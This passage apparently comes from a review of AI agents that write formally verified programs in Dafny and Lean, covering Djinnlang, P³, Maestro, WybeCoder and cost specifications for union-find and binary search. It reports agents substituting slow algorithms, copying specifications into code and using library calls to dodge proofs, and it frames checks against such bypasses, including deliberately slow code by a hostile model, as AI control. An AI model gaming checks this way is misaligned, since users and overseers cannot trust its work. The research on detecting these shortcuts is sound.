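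A follow-up by Vero's first author accepts the simple program as a starting point. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, note that proofs can push agents towards simple implementations and that none of the verified-code benchmarks they survey, including Vero, measures speed. They propose keeping the simple program and asking an agent for a faster one, together with a proof that both return the same result on every input. If f is the old function and f′ the new one, the agent proves

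for all x: f(x) = f′(x).

Everything already proved about the results of f then holds for f′ as well, and nobody has to write a new specification.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent found a faster program with a valid proof for 156 of the 189 reference programs in VERINA. Most of the gains were small, with a median speedup of about 12% over all 189, but 38 programs became more than twice as fast. One of these found the longest increasing subsequence by either taking or skipping each element in turn, so it explored up to 2ⁿ branches. The agent replaced it with a dynamic programming version that ran more than 4,000 times faster on the benchmark's inputs. To prove the two versions equal, the agent had to find a lemma that connects each entry in the dynamic programming table to the original recursion.

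Ye and colleagues didn't apply the method to Vero's substitutes. For sortedcontainers, it would mean proving that binary search returns the same position as the scan. That proof needs much the same window invariant that the agent avoided, but if it failed, the agent would still have a working program and 49 proofs.

Ties further complicate the proof for Munkres. When two assignments share the lowest cost, the exhaustive search keeps the first one it finds, while the Hungarian algorithm may return the other. Both answers are correct, but the two functions aren't equal, so the agent would have to prove something weaker, for example that both return valid assignments with the same total cost. Ye and colleagues allow such weaker relations but warn that one that is too loose could let a rewrite drop behaviour that other code relies on.

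## Djinnlang: two agents, one specification and programs hundreds of times apart in speed

Ye and colleagues started from a slow program and asked for a faster one. In a September 2026 experiment reported in *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin had agents write and prove a program from a specification, then try to speed it up while keeping it proved. They gave the same three specifications to Claude Code running Claude Fable 5.1 and to Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Claude Code and Codex are coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI that let a model edit files and run commands. Both agents completed every proof, but on one set of hard Sudoku puzzles Claude's final program took 0.13 seconds and Codex's took 47.84.

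### A specification with only one permitted output

In Djinnlang, a person writes only specifications. A translator turns them into Dafny files with gaps for the code and the proofs, an agent fills the gaps, and Dafny checks the result. The agent must also prove that the specification is unambiguous. With Pre and Post as before, this means

for all x, y₁, y₂: Pre(x) and Post(x, y₁) and Post(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂.

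A second proof shows that every permitted input has at least one output. `FirstAtLeast` would pass both tests, but without its last postcondition it would fail the first. The rule excludes many weak specifications, although a person can still write an unambiguous specification of the wrong thing.

To block known bypasses, the checking command also regenerates the specification, searches the agent's file for `assume` and similar devices, and confirms that the agent hasn't altered any statement it had to prove. The agent can still choose how to compute the required outputs.

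Henniger and colleagues present this as a form of AI control, meaning safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to subvert its task. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers outputs but not performance, so a hostile model could deliberately write code that is slow on some inputs. They also argue that nobody needs to read the generated code. This is reasonable if the only concern is correctness, but a user who never reads the code will discover a slow algorithm only by running it on a large enough input.

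### Three programs and no speed requirement

The team picked programs whose specification permits both an obvious slow implementation and a much faster one. Language models drafted the specifications, and the team checked them.

The Sudoku solver must return the lexicographically least solution, or report that there is none. One solution is less than another if it has the smaller digit in the first cell where they differ.

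LZ77 compresses text by replacing repeated parts with references to earlier text. For example, "abcdabcd" can become the four letters followed by "go back four, copy four", which makes five tokens. The specification requires the fewest tokens possible, so both agents' programs must compress equally well.

The third program is a virtual machine that runs programs in a small language with loops, arrays and recursive procedures. It must stop after exactly the permitted number of steps of the interpreted program, but there is no limit on how long the machine takes over each step.

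None of the specifications limits running time. In the first stage, the agents had a guide to the proof obligations, the verifier and useful proof tactics. They then received a second prompt to write a faster program that met the same obligations.

The line counts below describe the whole program after each stage, while times and costs are for that stage alone.

| Program | Stage | Claude: lines of code / proof | Claude: time, cost | Codex: lines of code / proof | Codex: time, cost |
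|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | First version | 303 / 929 | 1.8 h, $51 | 76 / 348 | 13 min, $4.31 |
| Sudoku | Optimised | 448 / 1,274 | 1.7 h, $36 | 197 / 468 | 7 min, $5.74 |
| LZ77 | First version | 448 / 2,339 | 6.3 h, $236 | 72 / 206 | 23 min, $8.87 |
| LZ77 | Optimised | 545 / 2,585 | 1.9 h, $84 | 210 / 356 | 8 min, $10.19 |
| Virtual machine | First version | 257 / 655 | 1.3 h, $73 | 187 / 395 | 13 min, $3.02 |
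| Virtual machine | Optimised | 1,440 / 2,564 | 12.1 h, $546 | 359 / 514 | 13 min, $7.37 |

Each agent worked on the three programs concurrently. Claude took about 21 hours and cost $1,026 in total, while Codex took 33 minutes and cost about $47. The dollar amounts are estimates at list prices, because the team used flat-rate subscriptions, and the two tools' logs don't record the same categories of use. Codex's costs in the table add up to $39.50, not $47. Its published totals for turns and output tokens are also higher than the sums of their rows, so the totals may include a session that the rows leave out. Claude cost more than 20 times as much as Codex by either figure.

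### How far apart the programs were

| Program | Workload | Claude, first | Claude, optimised | Codex, first | Codex, optimised | Optimised Codex time ÷ Claude time (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Hard puzzles | 0.65 s | 0.13 s | over 900 s | 47.84 s | 368 |
| Sudoku | 3,000 unique | 0.40 s | 0.31 s | over 900 s | 4.31 s | 14 |
| LZ77 | 4 MB of text | 0.91 s | 0.63 s | crash | 25.63 s | 41 |
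| LZ77 | 2 MB of DNA | 0.33 s | 0.24 s | crash | 28.55 s | 119 |
| LZ77 | 1 MB, periodic | 0.32 s | 0.12 s | crash | 3.26 s | 27 |
| Virtual machine | One billion steps | 76.9 s | 18.5 s | 211.7 s | 189.3 s | 10 |
| Virtual machine | Ackermann(3,10) | 27.7 s | 6.5 s | 787.6 s | 714.5 s | 110 |
| Virtual machine | Primes to 20 million | 23.6 s | 6.6 s | over 900 s | 61.7 s | 9 |

Henniger and colleagues describe Codex's programs as "three to four hundred times slower", which could mean 300 to 400 times or anywhere from three to 400 times. The first range fits only the optimised solvers on the hard Sudoku puzzles. The second roughly fits the workloads that both agents' programs completed, where the smallest ratio is 2.8, for the first versions of the virtual machine on a billion steps. Neither range covers Codex's first Sudoku solver, which hadn't finished the hard puzzles after 900 seconds,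 more than 1,300 times the 0.65 seconds that Claude's first version took.

They also report that two of Codex's unoptimised programs couldn't complete the workloads within reasonable timeouts. In their timings, Codex's first Sudoku solver hit the 15-minute limit and its virtual machine timed out on the prime-number workload, but its LZ77 program crashed after about a tenth of a second because it ran out of stack, the memory that keeps track of nested function calls. A program with a valid proof can still crash this way, because Dafny proves that a recursion eventually ends without checking that the computer has enough stack for it.

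Claude's first version beat Codex's optimised version on all eight workloads. Most of the difference was therefore present before anyone asked for speed.

### Algorithm, data structure or optimisation?

The paper doesn't name the algorithms the agents chose for any of the three programs. It comes closest when it calls successive versions of Claude's virtual machine "naive, fast, and optimized". Any diagnosis has to come from the timings, the code sizes and what the specifications make easy to prove.

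How the speed ratio changes across workloads is more informative about its cause than its size alone, because a program can become much faster without a change of algorithm. In one rewrite that Ye and colleagues describe, an agent made a program 125 times faster by replacing a list with an array while keeping every step of the algorithm the same.

For Sudoku, Codex's optimised program took 14 times as long as Claude's on the 3,000 unique puzzles and 368 times as long on the hard ones. The larger ratio on hard puzzles suggests that Codex's solver explored many more dead ends, so the two programs probably used different search methods. If they had searched in the same way and Codex's had only been slower at each step, the two ratios should be similar.

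The specification also favours a simple search. It defines the least solution by requiring that, for each empty cell, no solution has the same digits in all earlier cells and a smaller digit in that one. Plain backtracking fills the cells in order and tries digits from 1 upwards. Before it moves from 3 to 4 in a cell, it has established that no solution has 3 there with the same earlier digits, which is the fact the proof needs. Faster solvers often start with the cell that has the fewest possible digits. The first solution they find may not be the least one, so they need further search and a proof that connects their order to the specification's. Codex's short first proof is consistent with plain backtracking, but the timings can't confirm that Codex used it.

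For LZ77, the specification gives the minimum number of tokens as a recurrence. In outline, if T(i) is the fewest tokens needed from position i to the end of the text, then

T(i) = 1 + min { T(i + length of k) : k is a token usable at i },

with T = 0 at the end. A program that follows this recurrence has a fairly direct proof, but a recursive version may nest a call for nearly every token, which on megabytes of input would exhaust the stack. That would explain both Codex's crash and its 206 lines of proof, though other recursive designs would crash too. Claude wrote 2,339 lines of proof, and most of its cost for this program went on the argument that its compression was optimal.

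The optimised LZ77 programs seem to find repeated text in different ways. Claude's took between 0.12 and 0.16 seconds per megabyte on every kind of data. Codex's took 3.3 seconds per megabyte on periodic data, 6.4 on text and 14.3 on DNA, where a four-letter alphabet produces many short matches. This suggests that Codex's program examined more candidate matches. The choice between calling this a different algorithm and a different data structure is partly a matter of taste, since an index of earlier positions changes both.

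The speed gap on the virtual machine seems to come more from data structures and optimisation. Claude's naive machine ran about 5 million steps per second, close to the 4.7 million of Codex's first version. The version timed as Claude's baseline ran 13 million, and its optimised machine ran 53 million. Codex's optimisation barely changed the billion-step workload, but it cut matrix multiplication from 217 seconds to 38 and brought the prime-number workload under the time limit. The two workloads that improved use arrays heavily, so Codex probably changed how its machine stores them. The specification permits either walking through the program's syntax tree or compiling it for a register machine first. Claude's code grew to 1,440 lines, which would fit a compiler but is only weak evidence of one.

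The agents probably used different methods for Sudoku and LZ77, while the virtual machines may have differed mainly in data structures and in how far each agent optimised. This is not algorithm substitution in the strict sense, because nobody had asked for a particular algorithm. It is closer to the main vericoding experiments of Bursuc and colleagues, where the model had only a specification to satisfy. The experiment also measures how much speed can depend on a choice the specification leaves open.

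### Effort and ability

Codex spent 28 minutes optimising the three programs, and Claude spent 15.7 hours. Henniger and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the programs' speed to how ambitious the agents were, and say it is unclear whether Codex would have caught up if given the same time.

GPT-6 Astra produced 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof for the Djinnlang translator, which is itself written in Djinnlang. The work took several days and cost an estimated $1,950. This suggests that the model can sustain a much longer effort than its short proofs for Sudoku and LZ77 required. In those two cases, the model may simply have stopped when the verifier accepted the program.

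Claude's first-stage task set no speed target either, but Claude stopped later or aimed higher from the start, so an agent that is free to submit a slow program doesn't always do so. But the paper reports only one run per agent for each program, and the repeated timings come from rerunning the finished programs. A second attempt by Codex might have produced a different solver. The agents also differed in both model and coding tool, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The team selected three programs with room for a large gap, so the results are a poor guide to the average task.

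### Proving the simple version first

In the two-stage method, the agent has a working, proved program before it attempts anything ambitious. In the second stage, the team accepted a change only if Dafny still verified the program and the program ran faster across the timed workloads.

Djinnlang's agents proved that the optimised program meets the original specification, whereas Ye and colleagues' agents proved that the new function equals the old one. Both proofs give the same guarantee when the specification is unambiguous, because if Post(x, f(x)) and Post(x, f′(x)) are both true for every permitted x, then f(x) = f′(x). In that case, an agent can use whichever proof is easier.

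The guarantee would require extra work from the faster algorithm when several answers are equally good, as with tied assignments in munkres. An unambiguous specification would have to define which answer to return, and the algorithm would have to find that one, much as a fast Sudoku solver needs extra work to find the least solution.

Optimisation accounted for $666 of Claude's $1,026 cost, including $546 for the virtual machine, and made its programs between 1.3 and 5 times faster. Codex's second stage cost about $23 and made a larger difference in two cases: a Sudoku solver that had timed out and a compressor that had crashed both finished. On the billion-step and Ackermann workloads, it saved only about a tenth of the time. A second stage gives the agent a reason to look for a faster program, but the agent can still settle for a small change that is easy to prove.

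Gains on larger software have been modest so far. Ye and colleagues had agents translate existing applications into Lean and then optimise 17 of them. The agents proved 92 faster functions equal to the ones they replaced, with a median speedup of 1.4 times. The whole applications ran only about 12% faster, because much of their running time was spent outside the rewritten functions. Most remained far slower than the original programs in C, C++, Go or Rust.

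When a compiler is improved, a single proof can benefit every program it compiles. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes agents that started from a C compiler with an existing correctness proof and tried to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the proof valid. Astra added three optimisations to the Lean version and proved each one correct; two of them shared an implementation and proof. The three included loop unrolling, which repeats the body of a loop to reduce the time spent on loop control.

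## P³, Maestro and WybeCoder: systems that try to keep the intended algorithm

Djinnlang's two-stage method accepts a slow program and speeds it up later. Other developers try to get the intended algorithm into the first version by instructing the model to keep it, planning the program and the proof together, or fixing the program before the proof begins. The published results give little evidence of how well these precautions work. Of the systems discussed here, only P³ has AlgoVeri scores that exclude programs with the wrong algorithm, and none of the teams compared runs with and without an instruction to use a particular algorithm.

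### Planning the program and the proof together

Most agents write a program first and then look for a proof, so they learn how hard the proof is only after choosing the program. Li and colleagues designed P³ to consider the program and its proof together. Their running example is a program that finds the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification requires the result to be in the list and no element to exceed it. A recursive program can take the larger of the first element and the maximum of the rest. Another can go through the list and keep track of the largest value so far.

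The recursive program has a direct proof by induction on the list, with the specification itself as the induction hypothesis. The proof of the other program needs an extra lemma that covers every possible starting value, which isn't in the specification. Both programs make about n comparisons, so an agent loses little by choosing the one that is easier to prove. However, the recursive program nests a call for each element and could run out of stack on a very long list.

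In other tasks, the program with the easier proof is much worse. Li and colleagues argue that optimising only for proof simplicity can produce programs that are inefficient, unnatural or not the intended algorithm, such as a linear scan in place of binary search.

P³ works in two stages. In the planning stage, the agent drafts several candidate plans. Each plan states the specification and any instruction about method or running time, how the program breaks up the problem, which library functions and lemmas it will use, and which invariant or induction the proof will follow. The agent rejects a plan if the program sketch violates the instruction or the proof sketch doesn't lead to the specification. From the remaining plans, it picks the one that seems to need the least proof.

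In the elaboration stage, the agent writes the code and an outline of the proof, then fills the gaps using Lean's error messages. It repairs small errors in place but has to return to planning if the proof needs an algorithm or invariant that the plan didn't include.

If the instruction asks for logarithmic time, the agent drops the linear scan before it compares the proofs, so the scan's shorter proof doesn't count in its favor. Without such an instruction, the scan stays in and would probably be chosen. P³ therefore depends on someone stating the method or the running time, as the team did for every AlgoVeri and VERINA task.

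The team's prompt also forbids the agent from switching algorithms while coding, and describes such switches as the most common cause of copied specifications and wrong running times. Another rule restricts `Classical.choose`, a Lean function that takes a proof that an answer exists and returns a name for that answer, without a way to compute it. Otherwise, an agent could use `Classical.choose` to define its output and never write an algorithm.

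One checker reviews the plan before the agent writes any code, and another reads the finished program. If the program does not follow the instruction, the agent has to make a new plan. AlgoVeri's judge gave the model no such feedback.

On AlgoVeri, ordinary Lean agents, which lack this kind of planning, abandoned and rewrote both the program and the proof in roughly 21% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 11% for P³. On Lean4Commit0, the team's own benchmark of 108 tasks from open-source libraries, ordinary agents did so in only 3% to 4% of runs. This fits Vero's finding that agents working on whole libraries rarely reconsider their code. Rewrites seem to be much more common on single algorithms, and each one gives the agent a chance to switch to an easier method. Li and colleagues don't report how many rewrites changed the algorithm.

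### A tree deletion that rebuilds the tree

One of the team's case studies is an AlgoVeri task to delete a value from a left-leaning red-black tree. The usual method walks down one path and rearranges nodes along the way. An agent that wrote the program before the proof tried this and reached 6,344 lines without completing the proof. It succeeded in 1,176 lines with a different method, which the paper calls "rebuild". The paper describes it only briefly, but the method appears to turn the tree into a list, remove the value and build a new tree. P³ compared sketches of both methods, chose the rebuild and finished in 1,105 lines after about 34 minutes.

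Rebuilding a tree means processing every value in it, whereas the usual deletion from a red-black tree with a million values follows a path of at most about 40 nodes. So P³ seems to have made a substitution despite its rule against them. The instruction for this task, which the paper doesn't print, may have permitted a rebuild, or the final checker may have missed the difference. Li and colleagues present the case as a success for planning, and it is one if the aim is to finish the proof, but it also shows that a plan can pass the instruction check and still replace a fast operation with a slow one.

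### A separate agent for the code

*Maestro* has one agent, the coder, write the code and other agents write the proofs. The coder's instructions put correctness first, which includes using the requested algorithm as well as meeting the formal specification. Fidelity and efficiency come next, so the coder must follow any stated method or running time and otherwise use a suitable standard algorithm. Ease of proof comes last. The coder may consider it only when choosing between designs that are equally correct and efficient, and may not slow a program down to simplify its proof.

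Maestro and P³ differ most when a task doesn't mention a method. If the search task includes no instruction about speed, P³'s selection rule favours the linear scan, while Maestro's ranking favours binary search. Maestro's approach is therefore better suited to benchmarks like that of Bursuc and colleagues, where the model receives only a specification.

The division of labour also gives the coder less reason to substitute a simpler algorithm, because it doesn't have to prove anything about its program. A judge runs the program on small inputs, checks the outputs against the specification and reads the code. Its instructions are to reject brute force and needless slowdowns even if the program passes every test. Later, the coder has to repair the program if a prover finds an input on which it is wrong and Lean confirms it, but not just because the proof is difficult.

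The paper prints part of one AlgoVeri solution, for maximum bipartite matching. The input could represent workers and the jobs each can do, and the program must return the largest number of workers who can each have a different job. Suppose Ann can do jobs 1 and 2, and Bob can do only job 1. If Ann already has job 1, the program can move her to job 2 and give job 1 to Bob. Kuhn's algorithm looks for such a chain of moves for each worker in turn.

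With Claude Fable 5, Maestro implemented Kuhn's algorithm and proved it correct in an hour, using 1,269 lines in total. The hardest part was showing that when the search fails for a new worker, the current matching is still as large as possible. A program that tried every set of worker–job pairs would not need this argument, but even 30 pairs give about a billion sets to try. The baseline, a plain coding agent, didn't solve the task.

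The textbook algorithm does not meet the specification of another AlgoVeri task, push-relabel, which is also a maximum-flow method. The specification departs from the usual definition when the input lists the same link twice. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 both wrote the standard algorithm, which passed all the judge's tests, but during the proof a prover found a network on which the program violated the specification. The coder revised the program, and with Opus 5 the provers then completed the proof.

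### Locking the program before the proof

P³ and Maestro rely on a language model to detect a substitution. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) largely avoid this reliance by settling the program before the proof begins. They use Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The agent transcribes a published algorithm into pseudocode, points out ambiguities and drafts a contract. A person reviews and approves the pseudocode and the contract. A tool then generates a Dafny program from them, along with a Python version for testing on random inputs.

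From then on, automatic checks reject changes to the generated code or the contract, and the agent can add only ghost code. The checks also reject changes to the definitions that the contract uses, because weakening one would weaken the contract without changing its text.

During the proof, the agent is therefore in much the same position as in Vero's proof-only mode, and nobody has to judge whether it kept the algorithm. The algorithm could still change earlier, if the agent transcribed it wrongly and the reviewer missed the error. The generated program could also run more slowly than the published algorithm, because the team leaves low-level and language-specific optimisation out of scope.

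Wesselink and colleagues completed 37 verifications this way, mostly of graph algorithms, with more than 74,000 lines of Dafny in total. They include three methods for maximum flow:

| Algorithm | Lines of Dafny | Lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ford-Fulkerson | 832 | 23 |
| Edmonds-Karp | 853 | 25 |
| Push-relabel | 1,336 | 49 |

Edmonds-Karp can need far fewer rounds than Ford-Fulkerson, as in the network with the narrow middle link, but its file is only 21 lines longer. This is probably because the contract covers the flow and not the number of rounds, so the two proofs can use nearly the same argument. Replacing Edmonds-Karp with Ford-Fulkerson would save an agent little proof work, but replacing push-relabel with either would save considerably more. The line counts include definitions and depend on how the agent organised each proof, so they are only a rough guide to the incentive to substitute.

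Keeping the intended algorithm can make verification slow. Verifying an algorithm for biconnected components took 123 calendar days, including periods when work stopped until the team had a new proof technique. An agent free to choose its own program might have finished much sooner with a simpler one. Other verifications were quick. Edmonds' blossom algorithm, a demanding matching method, took a day to verify.

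The evaluation consists of finished verifications and four case studies, with no comparison group. It shows that an agent can prove difficult algorithms correct without changing them, but not how often the workflow fails or how often an agent would have changed the program without the lock.

### Functional programs for imperative tasks

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related kind of substitution. The system is meant to produce imperative programs, which update variables and arrays, often in loops. It uses Velvet, a Dafny-like language inside Lean. An SMT solver handles the easier proof goals, and language-model agents prove the rest in Lean.

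Velvet programs can call any ordinary Lean function, so a model can write a functional program and wrap it in a single `return` statement. On one VERINA task, the model had to count the numbers below a threshold, and the specification already contained a Lean expression that computed the count. The model copied that expression into the program and returned the result, so the program had no loop and needed no invariant.

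To prevent copying, Gloeckle and colleagues restrict the program, whereas CLEVER rewrote the specifications. Their prompts require an imperative implementation, and a language model judges whether the result is one. The program may call a Lean function in its main computation only if the call takes constant time. This rule would also exclude the library merge sort that agents used in Vero. Invariants and other proof-only code can still use functional definitions.

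The rule lowered GPT-5's success rate on the VERINA tasks from 75.1% (142 of 189) to 51.9% (98 of 189). Gloeckle and colleagues reviewed the new programs by hand and found them properly imperative.

This is the closest any system in this section comes to an experiment on keeping to the requested kind of program. We can't infer from the drop of 44 tasks how many programs the judge rejected, because the second run probably also used a different prompt. The drop also measures programming style more than the choice of algorithm. A functional program that counts the numbers below a threshold reads each number once, just as a loop does, so the rule can reject a program that is as fast as the one requested.

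The rule can also let a slow algorithm through, as long as the program is imperative. In their manual review, Gloeckle and colleagues found that models reliably verified simple scans and brute-force programs, but seldom solved tasks that needed dynamic programming or many array updates. Some of the models' solutions to these harder tasks used Lean's library to avoid the difficult part. In one, the description specified moving elements within an array, but the agent used a library operation that appends them. The team calls verification that accounts for running time a natural next step.

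When the researchers asked for sorting algorithms by name, WybeCoder verified the simple ones (selection sort, bubble sort, insertion sort and binary insertion sort) but failed on heapsort, in-place quicksort and an imperative merge sort. The researchers then split each of the failed algorithms into three routines and wrote a specification for each routine by hand. With this help and Claude Opus 4.5, the system completed heapsort, using 357 subagents. For quicksort, it verified the partitioning routine and the main function but not the step that connects them. For merge sort, it verified two of the three routines.

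Specifying the routines only partly restricts the choice of algorithm. Heapsort first arranges the array as a heap, in which each element is at least as large as its children. An array in descending order is a heap, so a slow sort into descending order could satisfy a specification that asks only for a heap with the same values. The published heapsort code is better evidence than the specification that the model wrote the intended algorithm.

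WybeCoder's best overall result on VERINA was 74.1%, or 140 tasks, while the baseline, a smaller model trained to prove theorems, scored 20%. For 12 of the 140 tasks, the agents proved that the specification was impossible to satisfy, so WybeCoder produced verified programs for about 128. It solved 62.1% of its translated version of CLEVER, compared with 8.7% for an earlier system on the original benchmark. The judge checked the programs behind all of WybeCoder's reported scores for imperative style, but not for whether they used the requested algorithm.

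### Which scores check the algorithm?

P³ and Maestro both have AlgoVeri results in Lean. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 77. The P³ counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Model | Score requires the right algorithm | Plain agent | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P³ | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 30 | 37 |
| P³ | GPT-5.5 | Yes | 28 | 34 |
| P³ | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 27 | 31 |
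| P³ | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 26 | 30 |
| Maestro | Claude Opus 5 | No | 69 | 76 |
| Maestro | Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 69 | 75 |
| Maestro | Claude Fable 5 | No | 69 | 75 |
| Maestro | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 71 | 75 |

P³ solved four to seven more tasks than the plain agent. It also beat an agent that always wrote the program first and the proof afterwards, which solved 24 to 31 tasks. On VERINA, P³ solved 72% to 77% of the tasks and the plain agent solved 59% to 72%. On Lean4Commit0, P³ solved 16% to 22% and the plain agent solved 9% to 14%. These scores also required compliance with the task's instruction, and each comes from a single run per task.

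Some of P³'s gain may come from following the instruction more reliably rather than from proving more programs correct. All the agents received the same instruction, but P³ also had a checker that sent non-compliant programs back. A plain agent that proved a brute-force program correct would get no credit. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how many programs Lean accepted before the evaluation checked them for compliance, but Li and colleagues report only the final totals. They also don't explain how the evaluation decided whether a program complied.

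On a Lean4Commit0 task based on *memchr*, a library for finding bytes in a block of data, the agent that wrote the program first chose an unbounded search and failed the evaluation of its algorithm. P³'s plan specified the finite range of positions, and P³ solved the task.

The team also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect. Using Opus 4.7, they let an agent plan its program but forbade it to think ahead about the proof. It scored 44.8% on AlgoVeri, compared with 48.1% for the full system. The difference is two or three tasks, although 44.8% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks (34 would be 44.2% and 35 would be 45.5%). This suggests that planning the proof along with the program helps slightly. Both versions received the instruction, so the ablation doesn't measure its effect.

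Maestro's main scores count a task as solved when the program compiles and Lean accepts the proof. Its judge should have removed many substituted algorithms, but the plain agents had no such judge and could get full credit for them. Maestro's lead of four to seven tasks may therefore understate its advantage at proving the requested algorithms. On VERINA, all four plain agents solved every task, so Maestro could not score higher.

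*Maestro* includes an ablation too, but it compares ways of coordinating proofs on FATE-X, an algebra benchmark that doesn't involve writing programs. The paper doesn't report how often the judge rejected a program for using the wrong algorithm, or what the coder would have written without the rule against slowing a program down. The software is open source and saves a record of each run, so other researchers could rerun it on AlgoVeri without the rule and compare the programs.

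## Union-find: stating the algorithm's cost or structure in the specification

P³ and Maestro rely on a language model's judgment. A grader could instead write a requirement about the algorithm into the specification, where the verifier checks it, or run the program and time it. Union-find is a good test of these options because the one substitution that Zhao and colleagues describe from AlgoVeri's outputs is a union-find program in which the model left out path compression.

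### Pointers before and after a lookup

Union-find tracks which items belong to the same group, such as computers that can reach each other in a network. Each item points to another item in its group, called its parent, except the root, which points to itself and represents the group. To look up an item, the program follows pointers until it reaches the root. Two items belong to the same group if their lookups end at the same root. To merge two groups, the program points one root at the other.

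Suppose five items form a chain: 5 points to 4, 4 to 3, 3 to 2, and 2 to the root, 1. Looking up item 5 follows four pointers. A plain lookup leaves the pointers unchanged, so the next lookup of 5 follows the same four. A lookup with path compression also points every item on the path directly at the root.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent before the lookup of 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
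| Parent after a plain lookup | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parent after a lookup with path compression | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

How much time this saves depends on how the program merges groups. Arbitrary merging can produce a chain that includes every item. Union by size, a common precaution, puts the root of the smaller group under the root of the larger one. According to *Simplified and Verified* (2025), a paper on a related algorithm, this alone keeps lookups to the order of log n steps for n items. Adding path compression brings the average number of steps per operation, over many operations, close to a constant. For up to n − 1 merges and m lookups, the total is on the order of n + m·α(m + n, n), where α is the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most 4 for any input a computer could hold.

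With union by size and 2²⁰ items (about a million), the deepest item can be 20 pointers from its root. A million lookups of that item follow 20 million pointers without path compression and about one million with it.

To write the usual contract, let P(x) be the parent of x, root_P(x) the item at the end of its path, and P′ the pointers after the lookup. A lookup of x that returns r must satisfy

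r = root_P(x), and for all y: root_P′(y) = root_P(y).

*Verifying Graph Algorithms in Separation Logic* (2025) also specifies union-find through each item's representative. Lookup meets this contract with or without path compression, because compression changes pointers but no item's root. The version without compression is easier to prove, since P′ = P makes the second clause trivial. With compression, the proof must show that redirecting a pointer creates no loop and leaves every root unchanged, including the roots of items whose paths run through that pointer.

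A badly chosen contract can even rule out the faster version, for example by requiring a lookup to leave the pointers unchanged. The same problem arises in Lean if the lookup's type lets it return the root but not the updated structure, because the program then can't keep the shorter paths.

### Requiring the shorter paths

A grader could add a clause about the pointers themselves:

for every y on the path from x to r in P: P′(y) = r.

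After a plain lookup of item 5, P′(5) is still 4, so the clause is false and no valid proof exists. The clause requires moderate extra work, because the specification must define "path" and the loop that redirects the pointers needs an invariant stating that every item handled so far points to r.

A different slow program also satisfies this clause. It always keeps every item pointing directly at its root, so a lookup has nothing to compress. To maintain this, each merge goes through all the items and redirects every member of one group. Merging a million items into a single group can take about a million passes over a million pointers, or 10¹² steps. The grader could exclude this program by limiting which pointers a merge may change, but the specification would then come close to describing the algorithm line by line.

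The clause also rejects good programs, such as those that use path halving, a well-known variant that points every other item on the path at its grandparent. Combined with union by size, path halving has the same bound on total time as path compression, but it leaves some items that don't point directly at the root. In *VeriContest*, a benchmark of competitive programming problems in Verus, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided clauses that unnecessarily require one implementation strategy.

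Structural clauses also describe only the state an operation leaves behind, not the work it did, so the rebuilt red-black tree in P³'s case study could satisfy any requirement that the tree be balanced. Nor can they distinguish binary search from a scan, because both leave the list unchanged and return the same position.

### Time credits

A specification can directly limit the number of steps a program takes. Such a limit can be proved with time credits, each of which permits one step. The precondition provides T credits, every step uses one up, and the program can't create more. If the proof succeeds, the program takes at most T steps. The credits exist only in the proof, so they don't slow the program down.

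Union-find needs a refinement, because a single lookup can be slow even though lookups are fast on average. Robert Atkey's *Amortised Resource Analysis with Separation Logic* (2011) lets a data structure hold credits that later operations use up. It builds on separation logic, a logic for programs with pointers in which a proof tracks ownership of each piece of memory, and it extends ownership to credits.

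Let Φ(P) be the number of credits stored in the structure when its pointers are P. Suppose each lookup receives a new credits and takes c steps. The proof must show that

c + Φ(P′) ≤ a + Φ(P).

With path compression, a long lookup shortens many paths. This lowers Φ, and the decrease offsets the extra steps. A plain lookup leaves P unchanged, so the two Φ terms cancel and the condition becomes c ≤ a. The allowance a must then cover every step of the lookup. Even with union by size, a has to grow with log n, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of α. A specification with the inverse Ackermann bound therefore excludes lookup without path compression.

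Arthur Charguéraud and François Pottier used Rocq (formerly Coq) to carry out this kind of proof for a union-find implementation. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, places it among a large body of machine-checked cost proofs. Other researchers have since extended the method. *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits* (2026) adapts it to parallel programs, with separate credits for total work and for the longest chain of dependent steps.

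Including a cost bound in the specification makes the proof longer. *Verifying Asymptotic Time Complexity of Imperative Programs in Isabelle* (2018) describes a two-part method for another proof assistant. For merge sort, the first part proves that the program runs within a time given by a recursive function, and the second determines how fast that function grows. An agent would have to do both in addition to proving correctness.

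### A step counter for binary search

Binary search needs no stored credits, so an ordinary counter is enough. In the Dafny-like notation of `FirstAtLeast`, the grader first defines how many times a window of width w can be halved before it is empty:

```
ghost function L(w: nat): nat
{ if w == 0 then 0 else 1 + L(w / 2) }
```

For w ≥ 1, this is ⌊log₂ w⌋ + 1. The method gets a ghost output, `steps`, which counts the elements it reads, and one more postcondition:

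```
  ensures steps <= L(|a|)
```

The binary search adds 1 to `steps` in each round and needs one new invariant:

```
    invariant steps + L(hi - lo) <= L(|a|)
```

Initially, `steps` is 0 and the window is the whole list, so the two sides of the invariant are equal. A round that starts with width w leaves a window of at most ⌊w/2⌋, whichever half it keeps. Because L never decreases as w grows, L(hi − lo) falls by at least 1 while `steps` rises by 1, so the invariant still holds. When the loop ends, the window is empty and the invariant gives the postcondition. The only new lemma is that L never decreases, which a short induction proves.

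A linear scan can't meet this bound. On the list 2, 5, 5, 8, 13 with target 20, it reads five elements, but L(5) is 3. The specification still doesn't require binary search, since any method that reads few enough elements would satisfy it.

### A counter that never moves

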